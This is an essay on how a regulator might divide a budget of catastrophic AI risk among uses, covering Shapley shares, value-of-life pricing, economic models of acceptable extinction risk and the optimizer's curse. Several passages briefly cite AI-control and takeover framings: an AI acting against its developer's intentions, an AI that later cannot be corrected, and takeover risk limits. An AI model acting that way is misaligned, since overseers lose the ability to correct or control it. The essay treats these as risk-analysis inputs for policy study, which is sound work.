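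A use's Euler share is the rate at which total risk rises as that use expands slightly. *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (Tasche, 2007) explains why banks like Euler shares: when risk varies smoothly, they are the only kind of share that always correctly shows whether expanding a desk a little would improve the bank's overall return on risk. However, Euler shares add up to the total only if doubling every activity doubles the risk, and doubling all four AI uses would raise the risk only from 10 units to 12. By Tasche's result, no way of dividing a fixed training risk can both account for all of it and reliably show whether expanding a use would improve the overall return on risk.

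Banks sometimes scale up the incremental shares until they add up to the total, which here would make each share 2.5. Tasche points out that the scaled shares generally lose the right signal too.

A use's Shapley share is the risk it adds, averaged over every order in which the uses could arrive. The first use brings the training risk with it, so it adds 8.5 units, and each later use adds 0.5. Each use comes first in a quarter of the orders, so its average is 2.5. Scaringi and Bianchetti (2025), in *Sharpening Shapley Allocation*, compare the main methods on bank portfolios and judge Shapley the best compromise, because it accounts for all the interactions and its shares add up to the total risk. The amount of computation more than doubles with each additional trading desk, so they estimate the shares for large banks by random sampling.

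Shapley shares can still lead a regulator to reject every part of a worthwhile programme. Suppose that the price of risk is 1 and that four uses yield 5, 3, 2.4 and 2. Together they yield 12.4 for 10 units of risk, so the programme is worth having. But the use that yields 2 has a share of 2.5 units, so the regulator rejects it. The training risk is then divided among the other three uses, whose shares rise to 3.17 units each. The regulator therefore rejects the uses that yield 2.4 and 3 as well. The last use yields 5 but must now bear 8.5 units alone, so the regulator rejects it too.

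The shares also depend on how a developer labels its uses. If it described two of the four original uses as one, their combined share would fall from 5 units to 3.67, and the other two would make up the difference.

A regulator can avoid these problems by not dividing the training risk. At a price of 1 per unit of risk, each of the original four uses yields 3 and costs 0.5 for the risk it adds, leaving a surplus of 2.5. The four surpluses total 10, which covers the 8 that the training risk costs. At a price of 2, each surplus is 2, and the total of 8 is less than the 16 that the training risk costs. The developer would need eight such uses to break even. Shapley shares may be a reasonable way to bill several companies for one shared model, as long as nobody relies on them to decide which uses go ahead.

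### Uses that reduce the risk

Some uses may remove more catastrophic risk than they add. Defensive security software can find flaws in a power grid before attackers do, and a system for designing vaccines can limit an engineered pandemic. If a vaccine system adds 3 units of risk by helping would-be attackers but removes 5 by making a million deaths less likely, its net risk is −2 units.

The benefit-to-risk ratio doesn't work for a system that reduces net risk. The vaccine system has a benefit of 10 and a net risk of −2, so it scores −5 and ranks below every use that adds risk. Sorting the negative scores doesn't help, because another system with the same benefit would score −1 if it removed 10 units of risk and −10 if it removed one. The ratio is also unstable when net risk is near zero. At a net risk of 0.01 unit, the score would be 1,000, and a tiny revision to either estimate could move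 the system from the top of the list to the bottom.

The regulator should instead multiply the net risk by the value of removing one unit of risk, then subtract the result from the benefit. The vaccine system removes 2 units, so at a value of 0.5 per unit it is worth 10 plus 1, or 11. The regulator should approve it before ranking other uses, which can then take up the 2 units it frees. By the earlier figures, removing one unit of extinction risk would be worth 8,000 lives, so a defensive use that did nothing else could be worth more than all the ordinary uses in the worked example.

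Counting net risk also creates problems. The system may help attackers as soon as it is available, while a vaccine takes years to develop, so an annual budget should record 3 added units now and the reduction only when it happens. A vaccine might also halve the deaths from an attack without making an attack less likely, and only a measure of expected deaths would include that protection. The regulator must not count the same lives as both a benefit and a reduction in risk.

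Banks meet a version of this problem when one desk's trades offset another's losses, which can give the offsetting desk a negative Shapley share. Scaringi and Bianchetti regard negative shares as meaningful but awkward in practice, and they propose two ways to remove them. Suppose the vaccine system's share is −2 units and the other uses' shares add up to 12, for a total of 10. One method sets the negative share to zero and scales the others down to 10, so the other uses get the credit for the vaccine system's reduction in risk. The other method drops the minus sign and rescales everything, which would assign the vaccine system about 1.4 units of risk even though it makes society safer. An AI regulator should keep the share negative so that the vaccine system gets credit for the risk it removes.

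Redwood Research describes a developer's trade-off between "safety" and "usefulness". In one of its definitions, safety is the probability that the developer's own AI causes no catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning actions that conflict with the developer's intentions. Usefulness is then the probability that other people cause no catastrophe. Suppose that deploying a defensive system raises the developer's own risk from 1 unit to 3 and cuts the risk from everyone else from 20 units to 15. The total falls from 21 to 18. If an extra precaution would remove one of the developer's 3 units but add 2 units elsewhere by delaying the defence, the developer should skip it.

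This reasoning suits what Redwood Research calls a "rushed reasonable developer", one that shares society's aims but fears what would happen if a competitor caught up. But any developer can describe itself this way. Two rivals may each claim to remove 5 units of risk by staying ahead of the other. They can't both be ahead, so a regulator who credited both would count a reduction that never happens. The claim also depends on what others would otherwise have done, which is a problem for marginal-risk analysis too.

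The author also doubts that anyone will impose a real risk budget. The author thinks a legal limit on the takeover risk a company may create each year would lead to efficient choices between safety and usefulness, but expects the true risks to be so high that a government which believed in them would do something much more drastic. If such a limit did exist, the author would distrust the companies' risk assessments, but would not think the limit too generous. When pressure comes instead from employees, outside assessors or legislators, a company may choose whatever measures satisfy them, even if other measures would reduce risk more efficiently.

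### Whether the risk must be negligible first

Some people think no benefit can justify existential risk near its present level. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) write that the benefits of AI could justify the risks "if the risks were negligible", giving less than 0.001 percent per century as an example. They reject the comparison with a new drug and its side effects because an AI catastrophe would affect everyone and extinction is permanent. They want developers to proceed slowly until the risk is negligible.

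Their example works out to a limit of a tenth of a unit of existential risk per year for all AI. The AI Futures Project's illustrative limit, 1 percent a month for each leading company, is more than a million times higher. In principle, ranking could still divide a tenth of a unit among the best uses. But it is hard to see how anyone could show that a frontier model stays within such a limit, so in practice their position leaves very few uses to rank.

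Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that humanity could lose the whole cosmos through extinction, in reply to enthusiasts who say that each year of delay means losing a galaxy it might have settled. This is the survival model with a very large W. If humanity could reach a billion galaxies, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of extinction by more than one in a billion.

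In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) challenges the assumption that waiting is safe. He compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will die eventually, and superintelligence might greatly extend their lives. Bostrom finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting if only existing people are considered. Suppose someone has 40 years left to live, or 400 if superintelligence goes well. Developing it would raise their life expectancy at any risk of immediate death below 90 percent.

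Both arguments fit the same formula, but W includes different things in each. When only existing people count, W is mostly the rest of their lives, which ageing will end anyway, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues include everyone who might ever live. In his forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that he has left the impersonal perspective aside and that an all-things-considered judgment would have to include it. His paper therefore can't establish that society should accept a high risk. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the position accelerationism and says he finds it abhorrent in present circumstances.

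A more modest reply to Hendrycks and colleagues works even if future generations count fully. Suppose other dangers, such as nuclear war, carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction per year, and a safe superintelligence would end them. Ten years of delay would then carry about a 1 percent chance of extinction, so the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from superintelligence by more than that. Delaying beyond that point to make the risk from AI negligible would increase the total risk of extinction. The forum post *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, on how much AI risk humanity should accept, finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble, although its author calls any such estimate very speculative. The author adds that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble even more. In the terms of the survival model, they require less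 benefit per unit of risk than humanity as a whole should, which is a reason not to let developers set that requirement.

Even if Bostrom is right, his argument covers only AI with a real prospect of curing the fatal condition. A patient who agrees to dangerous surgery has not agreed to extra danger for better hospital scheduling. A society that accepted a few percent of existential risk in exchange for much longer lives would have at least as much reason as before to compare how much each use of AI offers for the risk it adds.

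## How can benefits and catastrophic risks be measured on one scale?

To rank uses by benefit per unit of risk, a regulator has to measure benefits as different as a vaccine and cheaper hospital administration on one scale. The risk can be measured in different units, because a use that yields $50 million of benefit per unit of risk ranks above one that yields $20 million, whatever a unit of risk is worth. But the regulator also has to decide whether the last use on the list is worth its risk. For that it needs society's price of risk in the same units as the benefits, and economists usually express both in money.

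### What a small risk of death is worth

The value of a statistical life is the amount a group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the group would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists infer this value from choices people already make, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. The value describes small risks spread over many people, not the amount anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

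According to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), US government agencies routinely value a life at $10 million or more. At $10 million, avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of death is worth $10 to each person. One unit of extinction risk, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive, is therefore 8,200 expected deaths and costs $82 billion. One unit of risk of an attack that kills a million people is one expected death and costs $10 million. An AI tool that saved hospitals $30 million a year per unit of risk would be worth having if the danger were the attack, but its benefit would be too small by a factor of more than 2,000 if the danger were extinction.

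The figure of $82 billion overstates what the world would pay, because most people are much poorer than Americans. An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average consumption. Under standard assumptions this multiple rises with income, so poorer people would pay a smaller multiple of a smaller income. Under the paper's formula in which the multiple rises most gradually, someone who consumes a quarter as much as the average American would have a value of statistical life of about $1.9 million. If that person were typical of the world, a unit of extinction risk would cost about $16 billion.

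The lower figure measures what people can afford, and whether a regulator should correct for income is a question of fairness. The choice matters most when a use produces money but endangers lives. If a use both saves and endangers lives, as vaccine design does, the regulator can compare the deaths it prevents with the deaths it might cause, and any single value of life cancels out because it applies to both.

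### How much extinction risk could faster growth justify?

Multiplying a risk by a value of life works as long as the risk and the benefit are both small. This method can't settle whether to develop an AI that might end poverty but might also cause human extinction. In economists' models of that choice, the highest acceptable risk of extinction ranges from far below 1 percent to about 50 percent.

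Jones imagines an AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for every year it runs. Another year of running it gains 10 percent of a year's consumption, for each year that people go on living. It also costs 1 percent of the value of each of those years. Society should keep the AI running until a year of life is worth as many years of consumption as

growth rate ÷ annual extinction risk,

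which here is 10. The multiple now is six, so there is room to continue. If the annual risk were 2 percent, the ratio would be 5, and society should switch the AI off at once.

How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on risk aversion, which in these models describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. With a risk aversion of 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling.

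| Risk aversion | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57 percent | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27 percent | 2 percent |

Jones says he made up the two annual risks as illustrations, but his model does show how the answer depends on its inputs. Doubling the annual risk ends the project even under log utility, and raising risk aversion from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable total risk by a factor of eight.

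Growiec and Prettner (2026) compare two futures in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In the first, people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. In the second, AI takes over the main economic decisions and either kills everyone immediately or delivers growth of 30 percent a year. Their preferred assumptions are a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, meaning well-being counts for 3 percent less for each year it is delayed. On those assumptions, the second future is better only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent.

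They also consider a delayed disaster, in which an AI that starts out serving people well later stops doing so and can't be corrected. If extinction would come 50 years after the takeover, and the chance of immediate extinction is only 0.003 percent, society could accept a 1.2 percent chance of the delayed disaster. It could accept more of this risk because people would have 50 years of rapid growth first, and discounting shrinks the later loss. Society could accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away.

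These thresholds are even more sensitive to risk aversion than Jones's. The acceptable chance of immediate extinction falls from 45 percent at a risk aversion of 1 to about 0.001 percent at 2.

The threshold is the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction. It equals the share of the well-being from 30 percent growth that people would miss by staying with ordinary growth. A threshold of 0.28 percent therefore means that ordinary growth already delivers 99.72 percent of that well-being. Well-being in the model has a ceiling, and people are so close to it that great wealth hardly helps them.

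How close they are depends on how far present consumption exceeds subsistence, the level at which the model gives life a value of zero. Growiec and Prettner start from today's consumption, and their thresholds fit a level about 47,000 times subsistence, which implies that a person could survive on roughly a dollar a year. If people today consumed 50 times the subsistence level, the same formula would give a threshold of about 9 percent instead of 0.28 percent. Their conclusion that society should tolerate almost no risk therefore depends on this low subsistence level as well as on a realistic degree of risk aversion.

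Jones avoids this difficulty by fitting his model to the observed value of a year of life. With a risk aversion of 2, this puts well-being in the United States today at 6 on a scale with a maximum of 7, so even unlimited consumption would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most one in seven.

### Longer lives and future people

Extra years of life don't run into this ceiling. Jones observes that reductions in mortality come in "the same units" as existential risk, so they can justify much larger gambles than extra consumption can. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post that reworks his equations, reports that an AI that brought 10 percent growth and doubled the human lifespan would be worth roughly a 30 percent chance of extinction. Replacing 10 percent growth with unlimited growth would barely change that figure. Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery also relies on the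 benefit and the risk having the same units.

This matters more than the 30 percent itself for a regulator dividing a risk budget. In a rich country, a unit of risk allocated to medicine may yield far more benefit than one allocated to making people even richer. The difference is smaller among poor people, because extra consumption still benefits them a lot.

Counting future people can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Extinction would prevent them from existing, which lowers it, but AI might also allow many more people to exist, which raises it. The blog post supposes that AI would increase population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. If every additional person counts equally, the acceptable risk of extinction is 52 percent. If additional people count for less as the population grows, it falls to 36 percent under one formula and 8 percent under a more cautious one. All of these formulas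 are defensible, and a regulator could not use measurements to choose between them.

### What it is worth paying to remove risk

Asking how much to spend on reducing the risk avoids some of these difficulties, because a government can pay to reduce a risk without deciding whether AI should exist. If an American would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, avoiding a 1 percent chance is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's output per person (about $85,000). Jones points out that the payment buys decades of remaining life and that people could spread it over the 10 or 20 years before the danger arrives, at perhaps 5 to 10 percent of income a year. He cites the Covid-19 pandemic as a precedent, because Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

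How much a government should spend also depends on how much risk the money removes. In his baseline, Jones assumes a 1 percent extinction risk ten years from now. Money could eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, or 29.5 percent if society also values one future generation as large as the present one. Across ten million simulations with varied assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 percent. In a third of them it is zero, because the risk is too small or too hard to reduce.

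The spending figures are hard to reconcile with the value of $100,000 per person. Spending 1 percent of output for ten years would cost each American about $8,500. On the baseline assumptions, it would remove about 0.034 percentage points of risk, worth roughly $3,400 at $10 million a life, so even the first 1 percent would cost more than it is worth. The equations in the March 2025 version appear to compare the cost of one year's spending with the benefits of ten years' spending. If the cost of all ten years is counted, the baseline assumptions would justify no spending, and valuing one future generation would justify about 5 percent of output a year. Neither the value of $100,000 per person nor the case for cheaper or more effective safety measures depends on these equations.

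In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar valuation using cost-benefit analysis, the method governments already use for road safety. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 percent chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade. If such a disaster killed 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people, each American would have about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

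Shulman and Thornley care about future generations but give them no weight in this calculation. They argue that if governments treated the absence of future people as an overwhelming loss, they would have to demand extreme sacrifices from the living for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that. Counting only the living, they conclude that many available precautions are still justified. They acknowledge that their starting estimates are judgments, but their argument holds as long as the risk is above some fairly low level.

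A government that adopts such a valuation for removing risk should also use it when deciding whether to permit risk. If it would pay $1 billion to remove a unit, it shouldn't allow a use that adds a unit and yields $500 million. The valuation also depends on whose lives the government counts. If each person would pay $10 to avoid one unit of extinction risk, 340 million Americans would pay $3.4 billion, about 4 percent of the $82 billion that the whole world would pay. A national regulator that considered only its own citizens would therefore permit many uses that humanity as a whole should refuse.

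### Company revenue as a measure of benefit

Shipping regulators can weigh risk against benefit without assigning a dollar value to a life. They use a ratio of societal risk to benefit from aviation, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. Suppose society tolerates one death for every $1 billion of airline revenue. A ferry operator with $200 million in annual revenue could then impose 0.2 expected deaths a year, or one every five years.

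By the same ratio, an AI company that earned $50 billion would be allowed 50 expected deaths a year, or 50 units of risk of the million-death attack. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, doubt that the maritime ratio fits AI. They see obstacles to any numerical limit on AI risk, including that AI has many uses, some of them harmful, and that its risks are extremely hard to estimate. They regard weighing harms against benefits as a value judgment, and think regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limits.

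Revenue is a tolerable measure of the benefit of ferries, since it roughly follows how many passengers and how much cargo they carry. For a general-purpose AI model, revenue combines sales from uses as different as vaccine design and advertising. It also leaves out anything the company gives away, so a free outbreak-forecasting service would earn no risk allowance. If a company takes $1 billion of sales from a rival with a nearly identical product, its allowance grows as though society had gained $1 billion. Aviation accidents are limited in size, so the ratio of risk to benefit that society tolerates for them may not suit a danger that could kill a million people at once.

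### The gain over the safest substitute

The benefit of a use is its gain over the safest substitute. Even a good measure of what the use achieves will overstate that benefit if people could achieve some of the same things more safely.

Suppose a powerful general model used for vaccine design would save 500 lives a year and add 10 units of risk. A narrower model, with no knowledge of how to make pathogens more dangerous, would save 400 lives and add 2 units. The general model averages 50 lives per unit, but choosing it over the narrower one saves only 100 more lives for 8 more units of risk, or 12.5 lives per unit. If other uses can save 20 lives per unit, the regulator should license the narrower model and allocate the 8 units to those uses.

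Often the substitute for AI would achieve the same result, but later. If AI helps to develop a vaccine that saves 1,000 lives a year, and older methods would have produced the same vaccine three years later, the AI saves 3,000 lives in total. Crediting it with 1,000 lives a year forever would assume that the vaccine would never have been developed without AI.

The regulator also has to count the risk over the right period. If the design work takes one year and adds 10 units of risk, the AI saves 300 lives per unit. If the laboratory keeps the system running for nine more years at the same annual risk and discovers nothing else, the figure falls to 30. The regulator should therefore end an allowance for a single discovery when the work is done.

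The safest substitute for releasing a model now may even be releasing the same model a year later, with better protection against theft and misuse. Releasing it now then gains one year of benefits, which have to justify the extra risk however valuable the model may eventually become.

### Proxies, and what can be measured now

Regulators can seldom observe benefits directly, so they may count something easier to measure, which can badly mislead them. If a coding assistant doubles the amount of code that programmers write but increases software releases by only 20 percent, and people download no more software than before, a regulator who measures benefit by the amount of code would probably overstate it.

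Measuring the assistant's benefit by the extra code would give an estimate five times as high as counting releases. An error of that size could easily move a use from the bottom of a regulator's ranking to the top. Releases are also an imperfect measure, because a released program provides no benefit if nobody downloads it.

The error differs between uses, so a regulator can't correct it by scaling all the estimates down by the same factor. AI can speed up the early steps of a process while later steps hold back the final result. For instance, a model may propose thousands of vaccine candidates, but laboratories still have to test them on people. Counting candidates would favour the uses with the slowest later steps, and choosing the highest of many noisy estimates makes such errors worse.

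In June 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which presents the conclusions of a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Caputo and colleagues write that risk managers should consider the benefits society would lose by holding a system back, but that nobody can yet measure these benefits well enough to compare them effectively with the risks. Many benefits are diffuse. AI will probably help produce medical breakthroughs, but it is hard to predict how much one particular system will help cure cancer. Other benefits are hard to put on the same scale as the risks. Economic growth usually makes lives longer and better, but it is unclear how to weigh that against expected deaths from a terrorist attack, or how to count a reduction in loneliness. Until measurement improves, Caputo and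 colleagues want standards to concentrate on harm.

This is a sensible rule for deciding how much risk is too much, because it stops anyone from using a vague promise of future cures to justify a dangerous release. But it doesn't help regulators divide the risk allowed under the limit. A regulator who ignored benefits when dividing that risk would have no reason to prefer a vaccine tool to an advertising tool of equal risk.

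Choosing between uses can require much less precision than deciding whether benefits outweigh catastrophe. Suppose vaccine design saves 50 lives per unit of risk, and scheduling software saves hospitals $20 million per unit. Vaccine design ranks first as long as a life is worth more than $400,000. The American figure of $10 million and the lower one of $1.9 million are both well above that, so the regulator can rank the two uses without settling which value is right. If the software saved $200 million per unit, the threshold would be $4 million a life, which falls between the two values, and the regulator would have to choose between them.

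## Why do the best-looking uses tend to disappoint?

A regulator who ranks uses by benefit per unit of risk must rely on estimates. Even if those estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, the use ranked first will probably turn out worse than it looks. A use can rank first because it is good or because someone overestimated it, and usually both reasons contribute.

### The optimizer's curse

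Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that when several estimates are each unbiased, meaning right on average, the highest of them is biased upward. Suppose the use with the highest estimate is chosen. Its estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best use, which on average equals the best use's true value. That true value is at least as high as the chosen use's true value. So on average, the chosen use's estimate is at least as high as its true value, and it is strictly higher if there is any chance of choosing the wrong use.

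The highest estimate can be well above the true value. If three uses are all worth exactly zero, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten uses it averages 1.54, and with thirty about 2.04. A regulator who considers more proposals should therefore expect the winner to fall further short of its estimate.

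Disappointment shrinks as the real differences between uses grow, because the use that looks best is then more often the one that is best. But it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In 2007 they corrected a simulation error that had made several of their original figures too small. If the true values of three options are one unit apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 73 percent of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as originally reported.

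Auction theorists call a similar effect the winner's curse, because the builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid has often underestimated the cost. The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the optimizer may still be making good decisions. When all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice. But an AI regulator also has to decide whether that option is worth its risk. If the price of risk is 0.5, the best-looking of three worthless uses will usually pass.

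Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that a common way of evaluating algorithms can report a large gain where there is none. Several countries use algorithms to send refugees to the cities where they are most likely to find work, and two studies had estimated that such algorithms raise employment by 22 to 75 percent. Bastani and colleagues built a simulated version in which no assignment could do better than chance, then applied the usual method and got an estimated gain of around 60 percent. That method predicts each refugee's prospects in each city, chooses the assignments with the best predictions, and uses a predictive model again to estimate the gain.

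A common precaution is to make decisions with one half of the data and evaluate them with the other half. This removes errors due to chance, but Bastani and colleagues show that it can fail when the model is systematically wrong, because both halves then produce similar errors. They found 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science*, and all but two had evaluated their decisions with a predictive model. The refugee algorithms may still work. After seeing the criticism, one of the original teams produced new estimates that don't depend on predicted outcomes.

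A regulator comparing AI uses that nobody has tried would also have to rely on predictions. A second forecast from a similar model would not be much of a check on the top-ranked use. A trial that gave the system to some hospitals and not others would be a much better check.

### Why ratios are worse

A benefit-to-risk ratio combines two uncertain numbers, and the use with the highest estimated ratio is likely to have errors in both. Suppose ten uses all have the same true ratio, and the errors in benefit and risk are independent, each with a standard deviation of one natural-log unit, so that a typical estimate is too high or too low by a factor of about 2.7. Dividing benefit by risk means subtracting their logarithms, so the variances of the two errors add to 2, and the error in the ratio has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 log units.

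The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 × 1.41, or 2.18 log units. The estimated benefit-to-risk ratio of the top-ranked use is therefore typically about 8.8 (e^2.18) times too high. If only the benefits were uncertain, it would be 4.7 times too high.

On the log scale, half of the winner's error comes from overestimating its benefit and half from underestimating its risk. Its estimated benefit is typically about three times too high, and its estimated risk is about a third of the true figure. A use that a regulator budgets at 5 units of risk may therefore take 15. Approving the top three of the ten would reduce the error, but their true risks would still typically be about twice the estimates. So a regulator who fills a budget in order of estimated benefit-to-risk ratio can exceed the ceiling without knowing it, whereas an agency that overspends money finds out.

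Dividing by an estimated risk adds a smaller bias, even when there is only one use. Suppose a use has a benefit of 100 and a true risk of 10 units, so its true ratio is 10. If the risk estimate is equally likely to be 5 or 15, it is right on average. But the estimated ratio will be either 20 or 6.7, which averages 13.3.

### Shrinking the estimates

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose pulling each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it, and pulling harder when the estimate is less reliable. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and Smith and Winkler describe it as "disciplined skepticism". The method requires a prior, a probability distribution describing how good such uses tend to be.

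On the log scale the calculation is short. Let the prior have mean m and variance v, and let the estimate have error variance s². Then

adjusted log ratio = m + (estimated log ratio − m) × v / (v + s²).

With a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a typical use has a ratio of 1, and about two-thirds of uses lie within a factor of 2.7 of that. Now compare a speculative use, with an estimated ratio of 20 and an error variance of 2, and a well-studied one, with an estimated ratio of 8 and an error variance of 0.25. The logarithm of 20 is 3.00, and dividing by 3 gives 1.00, which converts back to a ratio of about 2.7. The logarithm of 8 is 2.08, and dividing by 1.25 gives 1.66, or a ratio of about 5.3. The speculative use looked more than twice as good, and after shrinkage it is about half as good. (These are medians. The adjusted averages are 3.8 and 5.8, in the same order.)

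Shrinkage lowers the high estimates, but it changes their order only when some estimates are more reliable than others. A commenter on the forum version of *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, which found that if reliability varies enough between options, the one with the highest estimate can predictably be the wrong choice. Estimates for AI uses probably do vary that much in reliability. Hospitals have years of data on scheduling, whereas the benefit of an AI system that designs new drugs depends on trials nobody has run yet.

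The right correction also depends on the regulator's goal. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, finds that estimating the value of the chosen option calls for a different correction from minimising regret, the loss from not having chosen the best option. An AI regulator has both goals, because it has to choose between uses and then enter the chosen use's risk in the budget.

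### Where does the prior come from?

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for priors in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He argued against donors who ranked charities by rough calculations of lives saved per dollar. He wrote that someone who took such calculations literally would let a child drown rather than ruin a $1,000 suit, on a wild guess that spending the $1,000 on medical research could save two lives. Charities would also have no reason to disclose how their programmes perform, because a vague estimate would count as much as a solid one.

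Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky. They imply that an extravagant claim with no evidence behind it should count for less the bigger it gets. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of X has an error with a standard deviation of X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claimed benefit of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and one of 100 shrinks to about 0.01. Some donors instead divide every optimistic estimate by the same arbitrary number, which would leave the second claim ten times as attractive as the first.

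One objection is that the prior is arbitrary too, as one of Karnofsky's own examples illustrates. The website BeerAdvocate ranks each beer as though it had already received ten average reviews, so a new beer with a few perfect scores doesn't go straight to the top. The site gives no reason for choosing ten. Karnofsky believed that it had once used a larger number, and that the change had dramatically reshuffled the rankings. BeerAdvocate does know the average score of all its beers, but it is unclear whether an AI system that designs vaccines should be compared with earlier vaccine tools, all medical software or all AI products.

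The choice of prior can reverse the order of the two uses above:

| Prior | Speculative use (estimate 20) | Well-studied use (estimate 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical ratio 1, variance 1 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Typical ratio 1, variance 4 | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| Typical ratio 10, variance 1 | 12.6 | 8.4 |

David Barry, commenting on Karnofsky's post, found a similar sensitivity among charities. He assumed that a charity estimated to save a life for $100 was in the top 5 percent. If the middle 95 percent of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical one spends about $4,500 per life saved. If they differ only by a factor of 10, it spends about $260.

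Toby Ord accepted the need to adjust estimates but disputed the shape of the prior. He pointed out that a log-normal distribution can't describe health programmes that do harm or that save more money than they cost. The same problem arises with AI uses that reduce catastrophic risk overall, because a negative ratio has no logarithm. Karnofsky replied that most of his argument didn't depend on the prior's shape.

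Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), written by a former GiveWell analyst, argues that Bayesian adjustment works for organisations with plenty of data on predicted and actual results, which people choosing between novel causes don't have. It argues that making up a prior only hides their ignorance. The analyst prefers to assess each opportunity with several models and to favour projects whose results people can observe.

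Karnofsky had conceded much of this. He thought that people could rarely make formal adjustments well, and that he did better relying on intuition and checking it through open discussion. Amodei likewise thought the formula showed that raw estimates mislead, but doubted that it was useful for precise calculation. Another commenter, Jonah S., objected that the true values of charitable projects may differ by many orders of magnitude, and that intuition often misses such differences. If AI uses differ that much, a regulator who stopped using numerical estimates could miss the most important facts about them.

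The objection to priors shows that a regulator shouldn't trust any single adjusted ranking, but it doesn't justify going back to the raw estimates. Taking an estimate of 20 at face value means assuming that a ratio of 20 was no less likely than a ratio of 1 to begin with, which is itself a strange prior. Karnofsky made the same point against people who said their priors were too weak to matter.

A regulator can often check how much the prior matters. With a typical ratio of 1, the speculative use comes out ahead only if the prior variance is above about 3.7. This means, roughly, that the regulator would have to believe true ratios commonly differ from the typical one by a factor of seven or more. People can debate that belief and may find evidence about it. A use that ranks high under every reasonable prior is a safer choice than one that ranks high only under a particular prior.

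Companies that run thousands of online experiments can replace some of the guesswork by estimating a prior from past results. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe such a method at Meta. They warn that the results are sensitive to the choice of prior, especially after selection, and add a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment to reduce this sensitivity. An AI regulator could start with small allowances, record the predicted and actual benefits of each use, and build a prior the same way. This approach won't work for catastrophic risk, because a regulator can't wait for enough catastrophes to check its predictions.

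### Very low estimates of risk

Dividing benefit by risk moves the uses with the lowest risk estimates to the top of the ranking, and those estimates deserve the most suspicion.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why. A safety report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion is really giving the chance if its argument is sound. The argument could also be wrong. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

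P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the chance of catastrophe in that case is also 1 in 1,000, then the second term is one in a million. This is a thousand times larger than the figure in the report, and it brings the total to just over one in a million.

If these are annual chances, a use estimated to carry a thousandth of a unit of risk actually carries about one unit, and its benefit-to-risk ratio falls by a factor of about a thousand. A use estimated to carry 1 unit, based on an equally reliable argument, rises only to 2. Suppose the first use yields a benefit of 10 and the second a benefit of 100. Their estimated ratios are 10,000 and 100, but the corrected ratios are about 10 and 50, so the second use should come first.

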